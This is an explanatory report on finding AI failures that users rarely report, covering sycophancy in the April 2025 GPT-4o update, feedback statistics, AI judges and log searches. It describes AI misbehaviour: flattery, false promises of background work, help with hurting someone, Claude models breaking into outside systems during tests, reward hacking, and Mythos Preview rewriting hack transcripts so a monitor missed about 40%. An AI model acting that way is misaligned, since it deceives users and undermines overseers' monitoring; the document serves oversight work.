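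But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default, so more flattery doesn't always win more approval. This may be because the default was already fairly sycophantic. The tasks also gave people few chances to catch factual errors, and they might have been less forgiving if an error had harmed them.

Actual ratings of Claude show a similar problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. These users could object because they had seen the harm, while users who had accepted a false belief didn't know anything was wrong.

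### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it had trained partly on this kind of approval. The update combined several changes meant to improve the model's use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

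It's hard to say how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI didn't give results for a model trained with all the other changes but without that signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so the new signal may have added to an existing use of the same data.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the new version, given to a small number of users, with the old one. The measures included thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. These users seemed to like the update. But the test measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model was winning approval in a bad way.

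Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process had no test for it. The company relied on favorable automated tests and A/B results instead of the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought this was the biggest mistake of all.

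OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It spent two days monitoring usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its detailed account on May 2.

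The ratings correctly showed that people liked the answers, but not that the model was flattering them. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may well enjoy the answer and click thumbs-up. They would have to get several such answers, or compare theirs with other people's, to realize that the model calls most plans brilliant.

OpenAI recognized how serious the problem was only after the release. It concluded that the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. It also realized that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, that weekend, but it didn't publish the complaints or say how many there were. It is therefore unclear how much users' complaints contributed to the discovery and how much OpenAI's own staff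 did.

OpenAI promised a number of changes in its two statements:

- Treat problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgment and the A/B results look good.
- Add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and improve its other tests and A/B measures.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first.
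- Check more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behavior.
- Give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback.
- Announce even small updates and list their known limitations.
- Let users choose from several default personalities.

OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs data, and it still thought a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong. That seems right. A thumbs-down is a good reason to read a conversation, but a thumbs-up is only weak evidence that the answer was good. A developer that trains on ratings needs to test the resulting model with something other than ratings.

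### Feedback inside conversations

Users give implicit feedback in their next message far more often than they click feedback buttons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and another public collection, LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare chatbots. They labeled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error, explaining how to correct it, and asking for missing information.

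More than half of the later user messages contained feedback. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages did, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Most of the feedback was negative. The WildChat sample was random, but feedback is probably overrepresented in the LMSYS sample, which reused conversations in which an earlier study had found feedback.

Other counts are much lower. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite the WildFeedback dataset, where just under 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations were found to contain feedback. The gap comes largely from different definitions of feedback. Liu and colleagues count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, even though the user may never have mentioned labels before. Their figure measures how often people want something more or different from the model, which is not the same as a failure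 rate.

This feedback was also hard to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini, reading whole conversations, identified only about 36% of the messages the researchers had labeled as feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged were false alarms. A current model should do better, but anyone using one for this needs to check it against human labels first.

Praise in conversations has the same weakness as a thumbs-up. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers read some of them and found that users often praised the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were attempting a jailbreak and used praise to encourage the model to go further. Training the model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore teach it to comply with improper requests. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback, since they made up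 less than 3% of responses whether the user's reaction was positive, negative or neither.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether negative feedback is useful for training. They took answers that users had objected to and had GPT-4o-mini write better ones, either from the original request and the user's objection or from the request alone. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 examples of each kind. For comparison, they also trained the models on new answers to randomly chosen requests.

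On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on answers that used the objections beat training on the random examples in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it did worse in all four. Mistral trained on WildChat data scored 31.8 with the objections and 56.2 with the random examples. Training with the objections lowered Vicuna's score from 26.0 to 24.5 with LMSYS data and to 23.4 with WildChat data.

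This may be because, as the researchers suggest, the objections taught the models to guess at wishes the user hadn't expressed. Such guessing may help with a vague question and hurt when the instructions are already precise. If so, a developer should be careful about turning one user's objection into a general lesson. The user who wanted labels on the plot was right about that plot, but that doesn't mean the model should add things to every plot.

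The results also depend on how answers are scored. When a scoring model was given only the original request, it preferred the answer written with the objection in view to the one written without it in 19% of LMSYS cases. When it was also given the objection, the figure rose to 48%. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar split. Revisions made with user feedback fixed more of the problems users had reported, but an AI judge preferred the revisions made without it. To learn whether feedback helped, a team should therefore check both overall scores and whether the specific problem is gone.

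### Reweighting by topic

Developers can correct for one kind of selection bias fairly easily. If users rate some topics more often than others, the developer can calculate the share of positive ratings within each topic and then weight each topic by its share of all conversations:

Q = Σ πc·qc

Here πc is the share of all conversations that are about topic c, qc is the share of answers on that topic that are good, and Q is the share of all answers that are good. The developer knows πc from its logs and estimates qc as the share of positive ratings.

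Suppose an assistant has two uses, coding and general chat.

| | Share of conversations | Share of ratings | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Chat | 80% | 20% | 90% |

The raw average is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. The reweighted average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%. The assistant looked mediocre in the raw average because programmers, who had the most trouble with it, supplied most of the ratings.

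This works only if, within each topic, users are as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one. Suppose users rate 2% of good coding answers and 7% of bad ones. If 700 of 1,000 coding answers are good, those get 14 thumbs-ups, and the 300 bad ones get 21 thumbs-downs. The ratings are 40% positive, as in the table, but 70% of the answers are good. If bad chat answers are also 3.5 times as likely to get a rating, about 97% of chat answers are good and the correct overall figure is about 92%.

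The developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether 80% or 92% is right. For each topic, the developer sees the number of ratings and the share that are positive, but doesn't know the share of good answers, the chance that a user rates a good answer or the chance that a user rates a bad one. Many combinations of these three unknowns fit the data equally well, and collecting more ratings doesn't help. The developer needs some outside knowledge of how much more often users rate bad answers than good ones. If users are k times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and the share of positive ratings is p, then the share of good answers is kp / (kp + 1 − p).

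Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how well such knowledge works. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored answers to many prompts. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least seven out of ten, which 62.5% did. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some topics more often than others and, within each topic, rated bad answers more often than good ones.

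They compared several ways of recovering the 62.5% from the simulated ratings. The most successful started with informed priors, rough assumptions about likely values that the data can adjust. It assumed users rate about 7% of good answers and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one, and it allowed both figures to vary by topic. It made no such assumption about how good the answers were. The errors below are in percentage points.

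| How much more often users rated bad answers, at most | Raw ratings | Reweighted by topic | With informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but the 25 appears to be a mistake for 2.5. With informed priors, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points. At the ten-times setting, the four statistical models without informed priors missed by 22 to 33 points, and one estimated the share of good answers at 85%, which was far too high. But when there was no bias within topics, informed priors did much worse than simple reweighting because they corrected for a bias that didn't exist.

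The informed method is imprecise even when it works. In 50 repetitions at the ten-times setting, its 95% interval always contained the true value but was typically 40 points wide, which is too wide to show whether an update made the model slightly worse. Simple reweighting is arguably more dangerous, because its intervals were about six points wide and all 50 missed the true value.

The test conditions also favored the method. The simulated users rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic, so the assumed 7% was exactly in the middle. They were always honest and never gave a thumbs-up to a bad answer, so the test doesn't cover cases like GPT-4o. It also left out campaigns and dropped the data that didn't fit clearly into any topic, which was about half of the total.

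A real developer would have to estimate the ratio. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest dividing the number of thumbs-downs by the number of thumbs-ups, which gives the right ratio if half of all answers are good. But if there are two thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up and 83% of the answers are good, bad answers are almost ten times as likely to get a rating, while the shortcut gives a ratio of two. The 83% is the estimated quality of a real deployment that the paper uses to show how serious the bias can be.

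A safer approach, which they recommend as a check, is to have people judge a random sample of conversations, including ones that nobody rated. This measures quality directly. If the true figure is 80%, an estimate from 400 conversations will usually be within four points of it. With enough conversations on a topic, the developer can then work out the ratio for that topic and use it to correct later ratings until the buttons or the users change.

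However, the people who judge the sample must be able to recognize a bad answer. If users gave a thumbs-up to a wrong dose because it looked right, the answer still counts as good after reweighting, and a reviewer who doesn't know the correct dose will also rate it as good.

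## Finding the failures that nobody reports

A failure such as giving the wrong dose can occur hundreds of times a week without anyone reporting it. To find it, developers have to examine conversations that nobody reported. A popular chatbot has too many of these for people to read, so developers use other models to read them. Developers still have to choose which conversations to examine and what to look for.

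### Looking for users who become unhappy

Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, starts from the idea that people react when a chatbot lets them down, even if they don't report it or don't realize what went wrong. The method uses AI judges, which are models that assess other models' conversations, and has four steps:

1. The judges read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse. They read only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use the data to improve its models.
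2. For each of these, the judges consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. Someone writing about a death in the family may get sadder however good the answers are.
3. The judges explain what went wrong, quote the evidence and describe the apparent effect on the user.
4. Models group the findings and summarize them, so that staff can see patterns.

Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Sheahan uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine, not as a goal. A model that learned to keep people cheerful would probably learn to flatter them, as the GPT-4o episode suggests.

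The judges' findings included the spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data. The user's request could have meant clearing certain cells or deleting entire rows. ChatGPT assumed it meant deleting rows, didn't check, and provided no backup. The code ran as written, so an engineer looking only at the answer might have seen nothing wrong. The user's surprise and annoyance showed that it was a failure. The failure counted as only a minor violation of the Model Spec.

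In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for several hours, told it to hurry and asked where the work was. ChatGPT contradicted its earlier progress reports and finally admitted that it couldn't do the job. The judge compared ChatGPT's statements with each other and found that the promises were false. Grok's invented review queues were a similar failure.

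As a check, Sheahan compared the grouped findings for three models. GPT-5's problems were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve its tone, and it made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-5 at following instructions, among other things. These differences matched social media posts and OpenAI's release notes, which is good evidence that the judges detect real differences. Since people already knew about these differences, the individual cases are better evidence that the method can find something new.

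Sheahan also tested o1, o3 and GPT-5 as judges. The test set combined real conversations with ones in which people had tried to provoke bad behavior. The judges scored each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (the most severe). More capable judges gave scores closer to those of human experts and were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms, mainly because they missed fewer problems. Giving a judge more time to think helped less than using a better model. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this work. All three models are old now, and current ones are presumably better judges.

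Problems were more common in this test set than in ordinary use, so a developer should expect a larger share of false alarms in practice. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad conversations and 2% of good ones. If half of the conversations are bad, 98% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are bad, the judge correctly flags 90 out of 10,000 conversations and wrongly flags 198, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct, and someone still has to check the flagged conversations.

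### When the user stays content

A search that begins with unhappy users can miss most violations, even if violations are more common in those users' conversations. Suppose the user's mood gets worse in 10% of conversations, and 4% of these contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the search could find at most 400 violations among the 10,000 unhappy users. It would miss the 1,800 in the other 90,000 conversations, or 82% of the total.

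In one of Sheahan's examples, a user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT repeatedly helped with increasingly aggressive tactics. The judges found the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. If the plan had gone well, the user might have stayed cheerful, and the girl was not in the conversation to object. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges noticed it only because the user expressed distress in their messages to that person, which Sheahan describes as a fortunate catch.

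The remedy is to have the judges also examine a random sample of conversations, whatever the user's mood. They also need a way to check the answers, such as looking up the correct dose of a medicine. To detect calculator hacking, they need to see the record of which tools the model used.

The random sample also helps test the judges. A judge who sees an angry user may be more likely to blame the model, which would exaggerate the link between mood and violations. To check for this, a developer can have a judge reassess the answer without the user's later messages and see whether the verdict changes. Some changes will be legitimate, because in cases like the macro the user's reaction is the only evidence of what they meant.

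To study sycophancy, Anthropic examined one million randomly chosen Claude conversations and another 100,000 on which users had given feedback, all from March and April 2026, according to ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. The company used the findings to improve how it trained two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Using both samples is sensible for a failure that users often enjoy, because researchers can learn how common flattery is from the random conversations and how users respond to it from the ones with feedback.

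### Summarizing what people use a model for

Privacy rules may prevent staff from reading conversations that nobody reported. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to study these conversations in summary form. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes how it works. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. Another model then grades each summary for privacy from one to five, where one means it contains direct identifiers such as names. Clio also arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

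Someone who works with user reports can best use the summaries by comparing them with the reports. Suppose questions about medicines make up 4% of conversations but only 0.2% of reports. The answers might be excellent, or users might be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. The gap gives the developer a reason to check a sample of those conversations.

Summaries of what users want can easily hide what the assistant did wrong. A conversation where it gave a correct dose and one where it gave a dangerous dose would both end up in a group called something like "questions about medicines". A developer can have the summarizing model describe something else, such as whether the assistant contradicted itself or what the user objected to, but this works only if the summarizing model recognizes the problem.

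Discarding small groups also removes rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 50,000 conversations, a sample of one million will contain about 20 cases. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would discard them even if the software grouped them perfectly. The developer would need 2.5 million conversations to expect 50 cases. Lowering the minimum would reveal more failures but make it easier to identify the people involved.

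*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper on the system, acknowledges that some privacy risks remain. Personal information could get through several stages if they all fail in the same way, and summaries might reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying anyone in it. The paper describes regular audits of these protections and a plan to move Clio to newer Claude models as they appear.

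### Searching the logs for a particular failure

When a team knows roughly what it is looking for, it can use software that needs little compute to discard most of the logs, and a capable model only on the rest. A newer OpenAI method, LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"), seems to work this way. OpenAI describes it as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. A logistic classifier is a simple statistical model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category, and an embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. In a typical version of this approach, the reasoning model labels a small sample, the classifier learns from the labels and selects more conversations, and the cycle repeats. Because the classifier tends to select conversations similar to those the team has already found,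 it may miss the same failure in a very different setting.

Even a careful search can miss a serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of Claude models that had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. No users could report these incidents, because the transcripts came from tests and training. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident.

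Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the known cases again is a useful check on a search, but four cases are very few. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same company, so they may have been easier to find than incidents elsewhere. Before a team trusts a search of user conversations that found nothing, it should test the search on several dozen known examples that differ in language, length and setting.

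### Estimating how many failures remain

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 30% of all the fish. A developer can treat user reports and log review as two catches of failures.

Suppose user reports reveal 60 distinct failures, log review reveals 80, and 24 are on both lists. Reports had therefore found 24 of the 80 failures in the logs, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all failures, the total is:

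60 × 80 / 24 = 200

The team knows of 60 + 80 − 24 = 116 of the estimated 200 failures, which leaves about 84 to find. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimate of the total wrong by about 50 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. But an angry user is more likely both to send a report and to attract an AI judge's attention. Both methods then find the conspicuous failures, the overlap is large, and the estimate is too low. Here is one way to get exactly the same counts from a much larger number of failures:

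| | Conspicuous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that exist | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Found through reports | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found in logs | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Found both ways | 21 | 3 | 24 |

This example has 500 failures, but the formula still gives 200. The team would think it had found more than half of the failures when it had found less than a quarter.

Splitting the failures into conspicuous and obscure groups can help. The formula then gives 30 × 35 / 21 = 50 for the conspicuous failures and 30 × 45 / 3 = 450 for the obscure ones, and both estimates are correct. In practice, the team would have to guess which failures are obscure, and the estimate for that group would depend on only three failures that appear on both lists. If five appeared on both, the estimate would fall from 450 to 270.

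Some mistakes make the estimate too high. If the lists share 30 failures but the team misses six of the matches, it will get an estimate of 200 instead of the correct 160. The estimate therefore also depends on grouping reports correctly. The team should also leave reported conversations in the logs it searches, because removing them can artificially reduce the overlap.

Both lists miss any failure that neither method can detect, so the figure of 200 is better treated as a rough minimum than as the number of failures in the product. It is also a reason to try a method that works differently, such as having pharmacists check a random sample of answers about medicines.

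### What silence proves

The absence of reports is evidence, and its strength depends on how likely people would have been to report the failure. If each occurrence independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a report, the chance of getting no reports from 1,000 occurrences is:

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Each time the wrong dose occurs, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reported, because 5% of users notice it and 2% of those report it. A team that sees no reports can be fairly confident only that the error occurred fewer than about 3,000 times, since 3,000 occurrences would still have a 5% chance of producing no reports.

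For the formatting loop, which 90% of users notice, the chance of a report is 1.8% per occurrence. A thousand occurrences would almost certainly produce at least one report, and if there are no reports, even 165 occurrences are unlikely. A lack of reports is therefore strong evidence against a widespread formatting problem but weak evidence against a widespread medical one.

A lack of reports can still be weak evidence that there is no failure. Suppose staff think there is a 50% chance that an update introduced a failure, and that if it did, the failure has occurred 1,000 times by now. If each occurrence has a 0.1% chance of producing a report, receiving no reports should lower their estimate to about 27%, which is still high enough to keep looking.

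These calculations treat occurrences as independent, but often they aren't. If a failure affects only companies that have turned off the feedback command, even a million occurrences may produce no reports through that channel.

### Silence as evidence about a model's goals

Anthropic uses a broader version of this argument in its risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered whether the model had dangerous goals that it pursued consistently across many situations. It thought this very unlikely, partly because people had used its earlier models widely, including for high-stakes work, and Anthropic would probably have expected to see warning signs if any of those models had pursued such goals.

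Warning signs could also come from Anthropic's own monitoring or from researchers, so the argument doesn't depend on user reports alone. The company cites its visibility into how people used the models and researchers' active efforts to find problems. During a trial of Opus 4.6 outside the company, it also analyzed conversations that users had agreed to share. It found moderate differences from Opus 4.5, which varied with the method of evaluation, but no significant unexpected concerns.

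The absence of reports is some evidence that a model isn't consistently pursuing a harmful goal, because such a model would have many chances to reveal it. If it acted on the goal in 20,000 conversations, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a report, the chance of no reports at all would be about two in a billion. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence against misbehavior that occurs only in rare circumstances, and Anthropic accepts that its case against that kind of misbehavior is weaker.

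The main objection is that a model with a hidden goal might avoid getting caught. Its actions would then be hard to notice in any conversation, so having many conversations would no longer help. Anthropic acknowledged that such a model might not act at all, or act only in ways that nobody would notice for months. It considered this very unlikely for models at that level of capability, because it expected that less successful attempts would reveal the danger first.

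That reply becomes weaker as models improve. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the argument less weight because capability had increased more than usual from the previous model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still includes experience with earlier models as evidence, and separately claims that the company's models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. The argument from silence depends heavily on that claim, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated this ability.

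In METR's October response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

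The cybersecurity incidents give some support to METR's caution. The fourth was a break-in involving an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It was already in Anthropic's logs when the company published its report on that model in February, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The incidents show that a serious event can go unnoticed for months even when the model isn't hiding it. They aren't evidence of a secret goal, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four.

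Before deciding how much weight to give an absence of warnings, a developer should measure how often its monitoring of real use catches known problems. Anthropic ran a similar test on the system that monitors training, using examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of the tested hacks often enough to classify them as severe. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview access to the monitor's reasoning and had it rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, about 40% of those hacks no longer reached the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considered this second test unrealistically difficult, since it doesn't train its models to evade the monitor.

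## Reproducing a failure that does not happen every time

Reports and log searches give a developer a list of suspected failures. An engineer then tries to reproduce each one, starting by sending the user's prompt again. One good answer is not enough reason to close the report, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time still gets a good answer nine times out of ten.

### Why one retry settles little

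A retry can go differently because models choose tokens partly at random, favoring the more probable ones. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that this matters more for an agent, a model that uses tools and acts on the results. One different token can lead to a different search or code edit, which changes the starting point for every later step. Given the same complaint, a customer-support agent might ask a clarifying question in one run and hand the case to a person in the next.

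The random picks a model makes as it writes come from a generator that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the model, its input and the arithmetic on the chips are also the same, the model writes the same answer. This lets an engineer reproduce a particular bad answer and study it. To measure a failure rate, though, the engineer has to use a new seed for each try, because a hundred tries with one seed would all give the same answer.

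A seed controls only the random picks. Other differences between runs, such as changes to a web page or to what the assistant remembers about the user, need their own remedies, most of which Hydari and Iqbal also recommend.

| What may differ | Example | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The answer starts with a different word | Fix the seed to study one answer, vary it to measure a rate |
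| Memory, earlier turns and retrieved documents | The assistant remembered an old address | Save and reuse the complete input that the model received |
| Harness | A timeout made the assistant repeat a step | Run the same version with the same rules and time limits |
| Tools and outside data | A database has new entries | Use recorded tool results or a copy of the data |
| Model version | The developer updated the model under the same name | Run the version that answered the user |
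| Servers, hardware and region | The user's request went to another kind of chip | Send the tries to the same group of servers |

People outside the company can match much less of the original setup. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives programmers a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes to a model that keeps the same name. If the fingerprint has changed since the user's report, a retry that doesn't show the failure may have run on a different system.

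Hardware and batch size can change a model's answers even when it always chooses the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found this by comparing 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones largely removed the differences.

Differences in chips and batch sizes usually have small effects. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how they shift token probabilities. It found that the shifts can change the text, but differences in models' benchmark scores are more likely to come from the models themselves or the length of their answers. Long answers are more likely to change because they contain more tokens, any of which can differ. An engineer with limited time should therefore match the conversation before trying to match the chips, unless the reports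 point to particular servers.

Developers can remove the variation that comes from server load. Thinking Machines repeated the experiment that had produced 80 different answers, after changing the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. All 1,000 requests got the same answer, though they took longer to process. Consistent answers make debugging easier, but a user who words the question slightly differently may still get a bad answer.

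### Replaying the exact conversation

The most faithful test is to keep the conversation exactly as it was up to the bad answer and have the model regenerate only that answer many times. If the conversation is restarted from the first message, the model's early answers will vary, and the user's later messages, which replied to the original answers, may no longer make sense. If the failure is common in replays but rare in fresh conversations, something earlier in the original conversation probably made it likely.

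To replay a conversation, the engineer needs the complete input, including the system prompt, memory and tool results that the user may never have seen. If the reported conversation ended with an assistant emailing customers, replaying it a hundred times with live tools could send the email a hundred times. Engineers should therefore run replays in an isolated copy of the system with recorded tool results. A recording works only while the model makes the same requests as before, so the copy also needs a way to answer new ones.

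Before trying to reproduce a failure, the engineer should write down what counts as one. A program can check whether an assistant changed files it should have left alone, but a person or an AI judge has to decide whether a claim is false or a tone is cold. If the failure is rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as they can in a log search.

### How many tries are enough

The formula for the chance of seeing a failure at least once, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to independent replays of one conversation. Setting it to 95% gives the number of tries the engineer needs:

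n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 2% failure this comes to 148.3, so the engineer needs 149 tries.

| True failure rate | Chance that ten tries all look fine | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n tries produce no failures. The 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, because a failure with that rate would have a 5% chance of never appearing in n tries. After 300 tries without a failure, the bound is about 1%. In a product with a million similar conversations a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a week, so 300 clean tries aren't enough to rule out a dangerous failure.

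It makes more sense to record how often a failure occurs and decide separately how much it matters than to use a simple cutoff, such as accepting a report only if the failure occurs in at least half of ten tries. (OpenAI applies a 50% threshold to some bounty reports.) Such a rule is unreliable near the threshold. A behavior with a true rate of 30% will be accepted about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% will be rejected about 38% of the time. A bigger problem is that the rule excludes rare but serious failures. An assistant that gave the wrong dose in one conversation out of ten would be very dangerous, but the failure would meet the threshold in only about one of every 600 sets of ten tries.

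A report should always give the number of tries along with the failure rate. Six failures in 20 tries suggest a rate of 30%, but the true rate could easily be from 12% to 54%. With 60 failures in 200 tries, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%.

The rate also needs a unit, because two engineers could correctly report different rates for the same failure if one counts steps and the other counts tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, about 39% of its 50-step tasks will contain at least one error.

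### Removing parts until the failure stops

Once the engineer has a rate, they can start taking the conversation apart. Consider again the invented report about a coding assistant that rewrote test files after the user told it not to. The user saw the failure in three of five long sessions and in none of five short ones. This fits the idea that long sessions cause it, but if length made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the long sessions one time in 12. Suppose the engineer replays the moment of failure a hundred times in each of these versions:

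| Version | Failures in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| Exact replay | 31 |
| Memory turned off | 28 |
| Unrelated files removed | 33 |
| Full conversation in place of the summary | 2 |
| Summary with the user's instruction put back | 1 |
| Short new session that starts from the original summary | 30 |

With a hundred tries per condition, differences of less than about 13 points could easily be chance, so memory and the unrelated files probably don't matter much. The other results are clearer. The failure almost disappears when the model can see the instruction, even in a long session. It continues in a short session that starts from the faulty summary, so length mattered only because long sessions trigger a summary. The engineer can now discard most of the conversation and keep a short test that fails about 30% of the time.

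An engineer can shorten a very long conversation faster by cutting half at a time. If the failure continues at the same rate, the missing half was irrelevant and the engineer can cut again. If it stops, they put that half back and cut the other. Sometimes the failure stops no matter which half is missing, because it depends on something in both, and the engineer then has to remove smaller pieces one by one.

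Testing whether a change reduces a failure is slow when the failure is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has halved a 30% failure rate, an engineer needs about 120 tries with the change and 120 without it. For a 2% failure rate, they need about 2,300 of each. An engineer can therefore save time by first looking for a variant of the conversation that fails more often, perhaps a longer one, and testing changes on that. They should then check the result on the original conversation, since the variant may fail for a different reason.

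Testing many changes also produces false leads. If 20 irrelevant changes each have a 5% chance of appearing to matter, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Repeating the promising comparisons with new tries will usually expose the false leads.

The engineer next varies the request. They might replace "leave the tests folder alone" with "don't touch my tests", put the instruction in another language, or substitute a different instruction that the summary could lose, such as keeping a function's name. The problem may be narrow if only the original sentence triggers the failure, but if most variants do, other users are probably having the same trouble, including some who would describe it differently. If the failure rate ranges from 5% to 60% across ten wordings, the test needs to include several of them. Otherwise, the team may fix the failure for one wording and think it has fixed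 the behavior.

The engineer then runs the short test on other model versions, harness versions, settings and servers, changing one at a time. Doing this late usually saves work, because each comparison takes little effort once the test is short. But when complaints suddenly increase and the conversations have little in common, it makes sense to start with the servers and recent changes.

### The Claude bugs of August and September 2025

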